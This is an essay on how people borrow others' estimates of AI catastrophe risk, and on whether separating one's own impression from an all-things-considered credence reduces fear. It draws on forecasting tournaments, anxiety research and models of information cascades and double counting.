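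Field's results also have two possible explanations. The experts who thought AI would remain a tool tended to believe that people could always switch it off and that others overstate the risks, and they were less familiar with safety researchers' concepts. The worried experts may have become worried by studying the arguments. Or they may have picked up both the concepts and the worry from the same colleagues, as most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

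The best evidence against easy borrowing comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in AI or other dangers and some superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events over a year or two. They made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and could win money for explanations that persuaded others. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

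| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find out what would change their minds, but neither moved substantially towards the other.

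All these people knew that intelligent, well-informed colleagues disagreed with them, and most of them hardly deferred, though Lewis would say that they should have. Keeping their estimates doesn't show that they formed them independently. People defer to those they trust, and someone who took an estimate of 20% from her friends may keep it when a stranger says 0.1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts could therefore have heard the community's estimates before the tournament began.

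The organisers also gave participants earlier estimates to read. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that many others had taken the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the pessimists' answer and hadn't wanted to sound crazier than that. If so, some participants gave lower estimates because of Ord's, and no later discussion could change them.

The discussions may have been too thin to change anybody's mind. About half of the experts dropped out, as did 19% of the superforecasters. One participant remembered working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. They also found that those most worried about AI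 overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. A worried person who tries to take others' views into account may therefore overestimate the consensus on AI risk and defer to that estimate.

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This suggests that at least some of the participants' errors were separate, because if everyone had copied the same person, the median would have been no better than any one forecast. But these were short-range questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and the price of hydrogen, which had fewer famous numbers to copy than extinction does.

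The results don't help much with choosing whom to borrow from, either. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who did well were also no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

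### Measuring the borrowed share

This evidence doesn't show what fraction of a typical p(doom) is borrowed. Clarke's respondents named their sources but gave no probabilities of catastrophe, and the people at the summit gave probabilities without sources. A survey could ask people for their sources, their all-things-considered probability and their independent impression. The gap between the last two would be a first measure of deference, though it would miss people who mistake a borrowed view for their own and cases like Ngo's, in which deference in one direction cancels deference in the other.

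A commenter under Clarke's post proposed an experiment that wouldn't rely on introspection. Effective altruists would give a probability for some claim, perhaps about AI, then see the probability given by a specialist, an academic from another field or a layperson, and then answer again. The researcher could compare their revised answers with those given by the Upco rule, which multiplies the two sets of odds. Because the researcher would choose at random whose opinion each person saw, the experiment could show how much each kind of source changes people's answers. It would work best on claims that were new to the participants. The 59 leaders have been hearing one another's probabilities of extinction for years, so their first answers now couldn't show what they would have estimated before hearing any.

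## Whether separating the estimates reduces borrowed fear

People can borrow fear along with an estimate. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel suggested that deference had left some effective altruists and rationalists "more freaked out than they need to be". In September 2026, a far larger public heard a frightening estimate within a few days.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press admit in private that they are afraid (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own credence in extinction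 within the next decade at more than 10%. By 10 September, Coxon's post had over 150 million views. A Fortune reporter who covers AI every day felt that it was one more doomsday post that would leave the public anxious and unsure what to do (Fortune, 2026).

Most of this was testimony. Coxon told readers what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger told them his credence, so anyone who became afraid on that basis alone had borrowed the fear. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which gives readers a reason to worry regardless of his credence.

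Coxon's warning was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. He thinks Coxon reached more people partly because the public had since turned against data centres, and partly because repetition can make a claim seem more plausible. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. Someone who was unmoved by Sharma's warning in February but panicked in September had probably met few new arguments in between, although AI had also become more capable, which might justify some of the change.

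Separating the two estimates should help people like this if four things are true:

1. Their fear rests on an estimate they borrowed.
2. Working out an independent impression shows them how much they borrowed.
3. Once they see this, they lower their estimate, or it stops weighing on them so heavily.
4. They then become less afraid.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument by asking frightened people to write down both estimates and measuring their fear afterwards. The evidence on the separate steps is mixed.

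### Whose fear is borrowed

Many people who think AI may destroy humanity don't behave as if they were frightened. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned. In it, 53% said that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Few of them can have worked through the arguments, so most of these opinions were probably borrowed. But in the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The article describes an imaginary reader who sees the news about Hubinger's estimate, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email.

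Other people are clearly anxious about AI. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one American in four feels this way, though the figure comes from Thriveworks, which provides therapy and so has an interest in the result. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes therapists who are seeing more of this anxiety. One of them, Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, says fears about AI are now a regular part of her working day, even with clients who don't work in technology. None of this shows where the fear came from, or how much of it concerns extinction rather than losing a job.

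The best evidence on this question is what frightened people write about themselves. One of the most detailed accounts is *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum post by bethhw, a content writer. She first worried that ChatGPT would take her job. Then she came across Hinton in the media and began to worry that AI would kill her. She looked for somebody less gloomy and found a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. She spent a month searching articles for a sentence that began "most experts believe", and by the time she wrote her post she was using every free moment to look up the p(doom) of anyone who sounded credible. She skimmed most of what she found because she couldn't follow the technical arguments. She wrote that it was like having diagnoses from about thirty different doctors. She could no longer motivate herself to save money or look for a job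 she liked.

Her fear was largely borrowed, as Garfinkel would have expected, and she already knew it. She named the people who had frightened her and admitted that she couldn't assess their reasons, so she would have learned nothing new about where her fear came from by working out an independent impression. People who have forgotten whose estimate they hold can learn more from the exercise, but they also find it hardest to set that estimate aside.

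She also described herself as prone to existential anxiety and said she had previously worked herself up over a series of worst-case scenarios. AI may have become the latest subject of that anxiety. If so, even a perfectly independent estimate might have left her anxious about something else.

### Three people at 20%

Suppose a nurse, an accountant and the history teacher who listens to podcasts are all afraid of AI catastrophe, and each puts the chance of it at 20%, all things considered. The nurse has read the arguments and finds them weak, so her independent impression is 3%. The accountant finds them strong and has an independent impression of 40%, but he lowered his estimate to 20% because most of the people he trusts are less worried than he is. The teacher tried to set the podcasts aside and found that he had no independent impression of the overall probability.

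Separating the estimates may well calm the nurse. Seventeen of her twenty points came from other people, and she may notice that she gets stuck at the same step whenever she goes through the argument herself. The next time a podcast frightens her, she can ask whether the speaker gave any reason to accept that step or only sounded sure of the conclusion.

The same exercise may alarm the accountant, who has been thinking of the danger as 20% and now sees that he would put it at 40% if other people weren't so calm. Hinton's impression was also higher than his all-things-considered credence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum describes finding the pessimists' arguments fairly persuasive, then lowering their estimate to about 5% because of general doubts about arguments for doom. If the nurse's 3% is a reason for her to be calmer than someone at 20%, the accountant's 40% is just as good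 a reason for him to be more frightened.

Whether separating the estimates would calm more people than it alarms depends on whom they have been deferring to. Take three friends whose impressions are 3%, 10% and 47%, which average 20%. If each moves halfway towards that average, their estimates become 11.5%, 15% and 33.5%, which still average 20%. When they go back to their own impressions, two of them find a lower figure and the third finds a higher one, and the two falls add up to 13.5 points, the same as the rise. But if each had moved halfway towards a famous pessimist's 90%, their estimates would be 46.5%, 50% and 68.5%, and all three would find a lower figure when they went back.

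The argument therefore works best for people who have deferred to someone more pessimistic than they are. That probably includes many of the newcomers Garfinkel worried about, and many people who first heard about extinction from Coxon or Hubinger. Others have deferred to people less pessimistic than they are, or to people of both kinds. bethhw had friends and family who thought the subject was ridiculous.

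The teacher has no lower figure to reassure him and no higher one to alarm him. He can look for reasons by studying the step he knows least about, or he can look for better sources. Garfinkel suggests in a footnote giving a lot of weight to the average view among intelligent people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He calls this better than deferring to Yudkowsky but still far from ideal, partly because people who choose to study the subject may tend to overestimate the danger. Either search could leave the teacher above or below 20%, and he may be more anxious while he looks. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, written for people shaken by Yudkowsky's pessimism, points out that there is no broad consensus about p(doom) and encourages them to think it through for themselves. For bethhw, who already knew this, the lack of consensus was part of the trouble. She wrote that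 she didn't know how to cope with not knowing which world she was in.

### What a low impression is worth

Even the nurse's relief may be a mistake. If she had good reason to defer, 20% is still her best estimate and the figure she should act on, even after she has worked out that her own reading gives 3%. A patient who looks at her own X-ray and sees nothing wrong has no reason to relax if the radiologist has found a tumour. The nurse also took her own reading into account when she arrived at 20%, so she would be counting it twice if she let it calm her further.

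Even 3% is not a comforting number. Garfinkel's own estimate was about 3%, and he called it "still extremely high". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares a p(doom) of 10% to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most people would also refuse to board a plane with a 3% chance of catastrophe.

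The objection is right that a low impression isn't enough to justify relief. But it assumes that the nurse deferred well, and writing the two figures down gives her a chance to check. Suppose she reached 20% by averaging her own 3% with the estimates of three podcast hosts, who said 25%, 25% and 27%. She then learns that all three took their figures from one researcher, who says 25%, and that none of them had looked into the question. Counting the researcher once gives her an average of 14%. She now has a good reason to lower her all-things-considered credence, and she would probably not have looked for it if she had thought of the 20% as simply her view. (The accountant could make the same discovery about the sceptics he trusts, and his estimate would go up.)

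Reliance on one person can be just as hard to notice. Someone who replied to bethhw had been so frightened by a 20% estimate of all existential risks this century that they almost changed career. The estimate came from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, and he later said he had come to think the risk was less than 1%. The commenter was annoyed, and doubted that MacAskill would have done anything to repair the damage if they had switched. If they had written down "20%, from MacAskill", they could have seen that they were about to change career because of one person's opinion, though not whether that opinion was right.

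Checking the source also means finding out what the number meant to the person who gave it. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm. The nurse might have pictured Hubinger calculating his figure as an engineer calculates how often an aircraft part fails. If she realises that he probably didn't, she can treat the number as rough and expect it to change. This shouldn't comfort her much, because someone very uncertain who says 10% still thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die, and the uncertainty also means the risk could turn out to be higher.

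Forming an impression may help in another way, even if the estimate doesn't change. A second commenter advised bethhw to start making her own guesses about narrower questions, such as whether the law will require companies to test new models and whether those tests will detect deception. The commenter had been through something similar after Russia invaded Ukraine, reading everything they could find. They got no better information about Putin's intentions, but asking which events would come before a nuclear strike made their general dread more specific, and they knew which events to watch for as good or bad signs.

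Research on anxiety gives some reason to think separating the estimates could help. *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)* describes a model by Grupe and Nitschke in which anxious people may overestimate how likely and how bad a threat is, and may also react unusually strongly to not knowing what will happen. The model treats these as separate processes that involve partly different brain activity. According to *From Uncertainty to Anxiety*, uncertainty can also lead people to overestimate a threat. Someone whose estimate is too high needs a better one, but someone who mainly can't bear not knowing may get more relief from understanding what the outcome depends on. For the second person, replacing a single 20% with "3% by my own reading, 20% if I trust my friends, and 90% if Yudkowsky is right" could easily make things worse. Neither paper is about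 AI, so applying their findings here is a guess.

Another person who replied to bethhw pointed out that no belief about existential risk requires rumination or helplessness. This also weakens the objection. Even if 20% is the right credence, no particular amount of fear follows from it, so the nurse can sleep better without revising her estimate. But a good therapist might help her do that without ever asking for her independent impression.

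### Whether fear follows probability

Lowering an estimate reduces fear only if the fear depends on the estimate. The "risk as feelings" hypothesis, which psychologists and economists proposed in 2001, holds that fear often depends more on other things. People judge how serious a risk is from its probability and consequences, but their fear also depends on how vividly they can picture it and how soon it might happen. A person who imagines her children dying probably pictures much the same thing whether she puts the chance at 3% or 20%.

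Several older experiments fit this. Breznitz told volunteers to expect a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes, and those who had to wait 12 minutes had slower heart rates on average. In a study of insurance, people offered more for a policy covering death from terrorism on a flight than for one covering death from any cause, although the second policy also covered terrorism. Terrorism is easier to picture than death from any cause. On this account, Coxon's "by the end of the decade" may have frightened people more than the same probability spread over a century would have.

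Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested probability directly. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome that had either a 1% or a 99% chance of happening:

| Outcome | At 1% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People responded strongly to the probability of losing money and very little to the probability of the shock. If AI catastrophe is more like the shock, the nurse will hardly feel a fall in her estimate from 20% to 14%. A fall to zero might make a large difference, because in other studies people paid much more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a slightly larger one by a greater amount. But an independent impression of the probability of AI catastrophe is seldom zero.

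These results are less reliable than they look. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, but when they were certain to get it, only 35% did. Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation was that probability matters less for the more emotional prize. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any part of the work.

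The shock experiment may still be sound, since Klein and colleagues didn't test it. *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* mentions several other studies in which people chose differently when the outcomes were emotional, so the general idea doesn't depend on one pair of researchers. But the exact dollar amounts deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

*Sensitivity towards Fear of Electric Shock in Passive Threat Situations* (Ring and Kaernbach, 2015) provides better evidence that fear can follow probability. Thirty-two students each played 60 rounds of a card game. Each round, a student drew a card numbered from 1 to 10 and then waited seven seconds for the computer's card. If the student lost, there was a 50% chance of an unpleasant shock. The student's card therefore set the probability of a shock, from zero for an unbeatable card to 50% for one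 that was certain to lose. Ring and Kaernbach measured how much the students' skin conductance, which reflects sweating and is a common sign of emotional arousal, rose during the wait. The rise was steadily larger as the chance of a shock increased.

Earlier studies of this kind had contradicted one another. Bankart and Elliott gave 40 students eight shocks each, spread over 8, 11, 16 or 32 trials depending on the group, so the chance of a shock in any trial ranged from 100% to 25%. They found no difference in skin conductance between the groups. In other experiments, people with a 90% chance of a shock reacted most strongly, and in one, people with a 5% chance did. Ring and Kaernbach, whose own students faced many probabilities in turn, suggest that the earlier results conflicted because each person faced only one probability and had nothing to compare it with. Someone in that position may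 imagine, for example, that a rare shock must be a severe one.

A person who hears only "more than 10%" from Hubinger is in much the same position as Bankart and Elliott's students. A second number would give her something to compare it with, which might make her feelings follow the numbers more closely. That would be a real advantage of keeping two estimates, but waiting seven seconds for a mild shock is very different from living with the thought of extinction. The students also believed each probability when they saw it, whereas the nurse believes the chance is 20%, not 3%. If her fear does follow probability, it should follow the 20%.

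bethhw was sensitive to numbers, at least to some extent. She found it reassuring that the median AI researcher in one survey put extinction at about 5%, when the most prominent safety experts said more than 50%. But this was a second helping of testimony, and it reassured her without any impression of her own. She also went on searching.

People who hear the same figure can react very differently. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply. Newport was indignant in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes reactions that vary widely in kind and strength among effective altruists who expect powerful AI soon, some of whom worry that their own reaction is the wrong one. Circumstances matter too. One forum user had trouble sleeping while reading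 *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, in bed. They slept well again after they stopped, and they don't mention changing their mind about any of the risks in the book.

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, offers a more radical explanation. It suggests that people who meet to discuss doom reflect one another's horror until the situation feels steadily worse, and that the horror may begin in much older distress, perhaps from infancy. The author once explained to a stranger at a retreat how humanity was ignoring its real problems. The stranger said that he didn't understand all of it, but that the author seemed upset, and offered a hug. The author cried and felt better, although neither had learned anything about the risks. The post presents the part about infancy as a possibility, admits that it would be hard to disprove, and gives no evidence beyond stories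 like this one. The claim that frightened people frighten each other is easier to believe, but keeping two estimates wouldn't stop this from happening, because two friends who each report an honest impression of 3% can still scare each other by describing how everyone might die.

Fear also fades by itself, so stories of recovery are poor evidence for any remedy. The commenter who almost changed career over MacAskill's estimate had an experience much like bethhw's, and the fear was gone after a week. Anyone who had started keeping two estimates during that week would probably have credited the practice. A fair test would randomly assign frightened people either to write down both estimates or to spend the same time reading about AI, and then compare how afraid the two groups said they were a month later. It would also need separate results for people like the nurse and people like the accountant,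 because if the practice calmed one type of person and alarmed the other, the average could show no effect.

### When estimating feeds the worry

For some people, working out a probability could help keep the fear going. Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT*, written for cognitive behavioural therapists, describes clients who ask a chatbot for reassurance. The answer makes them less anxious for a while, so they learn to ask again, sometimes rewording the question until they get the reply they want. They come to trust their own judgement less and get no better at tolerating uncertainty, and the fear returns, often stronger.

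Looking up other people's p(doom) can work in the same way, and bethhw's search for one more credible expert sounds very similar. Making one's own estimate could work this way too. The nurse might go back over her 3% whenever she feels frightened, get 3% again, and feel better until the evening. If she gets 6% one day because she is in a bad mood, she has a new reason to worry and will want to check again. The comparison between chatbots and estimates is only an analogy, and someone who updates a forecast twice a year is in no danger. What matters is probably whether she is revising her estimate because of new evidence, which is a good reason, or to feel better, which isn't.

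The commenter who had worried about Ukraine told bethhw that fixating on a subject in every free moment makes people miserable and makes it very hard to think clearly. They recommended finding ways to stop, perhaps by setting aside a fixed time each day for research and spending the rest of the day on other things, preferably with friends who are good at being distracting. Others suggested a therapist or breaks from the internet. bethhw thanked them all and said the replies had helped her think the issue through, but she didn't say whether she was less afraid.

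The history teacher only needs to find out once that his 20% came from podcasts. If he studies how an AI might kill people, he may learn something that changes his estimate or at least helps him understand it. But if he is still multiplying the same three guesses every night a month later, he isn't learning anything about AI, and he would do better to stop until he has new information.

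## How deference produces information cascades and double counting

People who recommend keeping two estimates also hope it will stop a community from mistaking a few opinions for many. They usually call this danger an information cascade, as Aird did. The forum post *Dangers of deference* (2022) warns that groups full of deferential people make cascades worse by counting the same original evidence two, three or four times.

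Cascades and double counting are different failures. In a cascade, everyone reasons correctly from what they can see, but most people's evidence is never revealed. In double counting, a listener treats one piece of evidence as several. The engineer's colleague has already spoken to her friends, so he double counts when he raises his estimate again after she tells him "20%". This can happen without a cascade. The difference matters for AI because stating a probability does a lot to prevent cascades but almost nothing to prevent double counting.

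### Cascades in the strict sense

In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a theory of information cascades, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. As they define it, a cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on her own information.

Suppose a company has a new method for detecting dangerous AI systems, and the method is as likely to work as not. Twenty-one testers each examine it privately. Each examination has a two-thirds chance of being right, and the testers' errors are independent. The testers then take turns announcing "works" or "fails", without giving reasons. Each wants her verdict to be right, and if her evidence is evenly balanced, she goes by her own examination.

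Ann speaks first and announces what she found. Bob also announces his own finding, because if it conflicts with Ann's, the two cancel out and he goes by his own. The others can therefore tell what both of them found. Suppose both say "works", but Carol found that the method fails. Her finding cancels one of theirs and leaves one in favour, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the method works, and she should say "works". She would have said the same if her own finding had been favourable, so Dan learns nothing from her verdict. Like Carol, he has only Ann's and Bob's findings and his own to go on, so he should say "works" whatever he found, and so should everyone after him.

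Ann and Bob are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. The other four times they disagree, their findings cancel out, and Carol starts afresh as if she were Ann. So when a cascade forms, the chance that it is right is

(2/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = 4/5.

One cascade in five settles on the wrong answer. The chance that ten testers speak without starting one is below 2%.

If all 21 had stated their own findings, the majority would have been right 94.4% of the time.

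| Who decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One tester alone | 67% |
| The last of 21 in turn, when people toss a coin to settle ties | 71% |
| The last of 21 in turn, when people settle ties by their own finding | 80% |
| The majority of 21 openly stated findings | 94% |

An open vote among only five testers would be right 79% of the time, and the line of 21 does little better.

The formula for coin tosses comes from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research. The group does worse with coin tosses because Bob sometimes agrees with Ann by chance, and the others then can't tell what he found. When he sticks to his own finding, he is no more likely to be right, but everyone after him benefits. The review also describes people who overrate their own information and so improve the decisions of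 those who come later. This fits Lewis's suspicion that research depends partly on overconfident people.

A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If Ann is right 70% of the time and everyone else 67%, Bob should follow her even when his own finding conflicts with hers. Everyone else then follows her too, and the group is right only 70% of the time, down from 80%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ann fashion leaders. They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from deciding the case by speaking first.

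The order of the findings can change the group's conclusion even when everyone is equally reliable. If the first two findings are favourable and the next two aren't, the group settles on "works", but if the order is reversed, it settles on "fails".

Cascades are also fragile, and a single new result can break one. Suppose a hundred testers have said "works", but their verdicts reflect only two findings, Ann's and Bob's, because everyone else followed them. A university then publishes an examination that finds the method fails, and this examination is no more reliable than any tester's. The odds that the method works fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next tester who finds a fault now has evenly balanced evidence, so she goes by her own finding and says "fails".

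Even the possibility that the facts have changed can break a cascade. In an example from the review, the right answer has a 5% chance of switching after the hundredth person's choice. The next person therefore follows her own information, and a new cascade eventually forms. It has a more than 9% chance of reversing the old one, so the group changes its mind more often than the facts change.

### Why numbers carry more than verdicts

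The testers lose so much information because each can announce only one of two verdicts. If they announced probabilities instead, Ann and Bob's favourable findings would bring the probability to 80%. Carol would then announce 89% if her own finding was favourable and 67% if it wasn't. Dan could work out her finding from her number, and the next tester could work out Dan's from his. The last tester would know all 21 findings and be right 94% of the time.

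Patients waiting for a kidney transplant can only accept or refuse the kidney they are offered, so patients later in the queue can't tell from a refusal how close the earlier patient came to accepting. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who refused good kidneys because others ahead of them had refused them.

A few extra options may not be enough. The review considers people who pick a number between 0 and 1 and lose more the further it is from the truth, which is either 0 or 1. If their private information is right 70% of the time and they can choose only 0, ½ or 1, the first person picks ½ whatever she knows, because she would lose too much if she chose 0 or 1 and was wrong. Everyone after her does the same. With five options, the typical error of the eventual choice falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if private information is right only 51% of the time, even 49 options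 work no better than three.

Rounding p(doom) could hide people's evidence from each other. A reader whose own research moves her from 20% to 22% will still say 20% if she rounds to the nearest ten, so others won't learn from her estimate that she found anything.

Banerjee's original model is an exception, because people in it can choose any number and still form a cascade. They gain only if they choose exactly the right number, so copying a number that may be exactly right is better than choosing one close to it. This payoff rule doesn't apply well to probabilities of catastrophe, since acting on 19% is nearly as good as acting on 20% when 20% is right.

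### Double counting

A number can still include other people's opinions without showing that it does. Lewis adds a third person, Charlie, to Adam and Beatrice's disagreement about the oak. Adam's own credence is 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie each start at 0.4. Beatrice then moves halfway towards Adam, and later Charlie does too, while Adam stays where he is. Someone who asks all three for their credences and averages them gets a different answer at each stage:

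| | Adam | Beatrice | Charlie | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own views | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| After Beatrice defers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| After Charlie defers too | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The average rises from 0.53 to 0.67 although nobody has learned anything about the tree. When Beatrice defers, Adam's opinion gets half the weight in her 0.6, so the average contains what Lewis calls one-and-a-half helpings of Adam. After Charlie defers too, two of the three helpings in the average are Adam's.

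Asking more people doesn't help. If a hundred people start at 0.4 and each moves halfway towards Adam's credence of 0.8, the average of all 101 credences is 0.60, compared with 0.40 without deference. Adam's credence gets about half the weight in that average, when it should get about 1%.

Averaging keeps the answer between the lowest and highest figures, but multiplying odds may not. Someone who thinks Adam, Beatrice and Charlie have separate evidence might multiply their odds, starting from an even prior. Their independent impressions would give 64%, but their credences after Beatrice and Charlie defer to Adam would give 90%, which is higher than any of the three credences.

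Double counting can also give extra weight to whoever defers least. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes two equally reliable doctors, Ash and Violet, who compare their diagnoses. When the diagnoses conflict, Violet always keeps hers and Ash always suspends judgement. The two original diagnoses balance exactly, but a patient who hears only the final opinions learns that one doctor is unsure and the other is sure, so he concludes that Violet is probably right. Ash is unsure only because Violet disagreed, so the patient has counted Violet's opinion twice.

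The same thing can happen in any community where modest people move towards confident ones. An outsider who averages everyone's stated beliefs will mostly get the views of the people who didn't move, whether or not those people know more. The patient would do better to ask each doctor for their original diagnosis.

The two failures can reinforce each other. In a strict cascade, Dan knows that Carol's verdict tells him nothing about the method. If he instead treats every verdict as a separate finding, then after ten people have said "works" he will think the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, when they are still 4 to 1. One unfavourable examination should be enough to make him go by his own finding, but he will barely notice it. So double counting can remove the fragility that would otherwise let a group correct its mistake.

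### Cascades and repeated evidence in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the testers' problem into a game in which participants guessed which of two urns the experimenter was drawing from. Each participant saw one private draw, which in the main version pointed to the right urn two times in three, and then announced a guess in front of the others. Correct guesses earned money. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them.

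But people in these games often trust their own draw when they would do better to follow the others. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants (figures quoted in *The Wisdom Of Others*, a post on Overcoming Bias). A player should abandon her own draw as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following the others was best, players made the wrong choice more often than not. According to the working paper, they earned 53% of the possible payoff in these cases, only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

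In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that these figures exaggerate the mistake because Weizsäcker had estimated quantities that were already known, such as how reliable the draws were. According to FORRT, players in their reanalysis still departed from what was rational, but by significantly less.

A threshold of 2 to 1 would matter for the testers. Carol's odds of being wrong are exactly 2 to 1, so the average player in her place would be on the borderline. If every tester went by her own finding at those odds, and everyone knew it, a cascade would start only when one verdict was three ahead of the other instead of two, and only one cascade in nine would be wrong. Carol would be wrong more often, but the people after her would learn what she had found.

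It is hard to say whether people are this stubborn about AI. Unlike a player who has drawn a ball from an urn, someone who has read a few essays about AI catastrophe doesn't know exactly how strong her evidence is, so she may defer to others much sooner. The review also mentions a field experiment in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices against their own information.

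Another set of experiments tested whether people notice that several reports share a source. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced a separate and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's estimate with that of a different computer. The participants knew how the intermediaries worked, so they had enough information to undo the averaging.

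In one round the true number was 10, and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The participants with intermediaries saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling each intermediary's report and subtracting 12 recovers the original 9, 10 and 0. Someone who simply averages the four reports gets 9.88, because all four include A's estimate of 12. The median answer in this group was 9.2, compared with 7.95 in the group who saw the separate estimates. In all ten such rounds, the two groups' medians differed in the direction that double counting would produce, and in nine the difference was statistically significant.

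In the published version of their study (2019), Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 meant correcting fully for the overlap and 1 meant ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate estimates. Tripling the stakes hardly changed this, and people didn't improve over the ten rounds, though they received no feedback. Participants differed a lot, and in a model with two types of people, about 17% hardly double counted while the rest did so heavily. The median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, and nearly as far when the experimenters drew attention to the separate estimates behind the reports. So most people seem able to make the correction once they see that they need to.

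The mistake also appeared in more natural settings. In the 2013 version, participants read two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth and didn't adjust enough for the overlap. When other participants traded assets based on such reports, prices rose too high after a high first estimate and fell too low after a low one, so competition between traders didn't remove the error. Enke and Zimmermann suggest that double counting might also explain why groups often end a discussion with more extreme views than their members started with. If everyone has read the same thing and treats everyone else's agreement as new evidence, they will all become more certain.

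Players in the urn games listened to others too little, while participants in the container experiment were swayed too much. These results are compatible because they concern different mistakes. A person can give other people's opinions too little weight overall and still overestimate how many separate opinions there are.

### Which failure fits p(doom)

None of these experiments was about AI, but some features of the debate resemble a cascade. Well-known people state their views in public one after another, and newcomers usually hear the most famous ones first, much as the testers hear Ann. Forming even a rough impression of one's own also takes weeks of reading. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that people in their models eventually stop acquiring private information if it costs even a little. *Dangers of deference* describes a similar effect, in which people who are going to defer anyway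 see less point in learning more.

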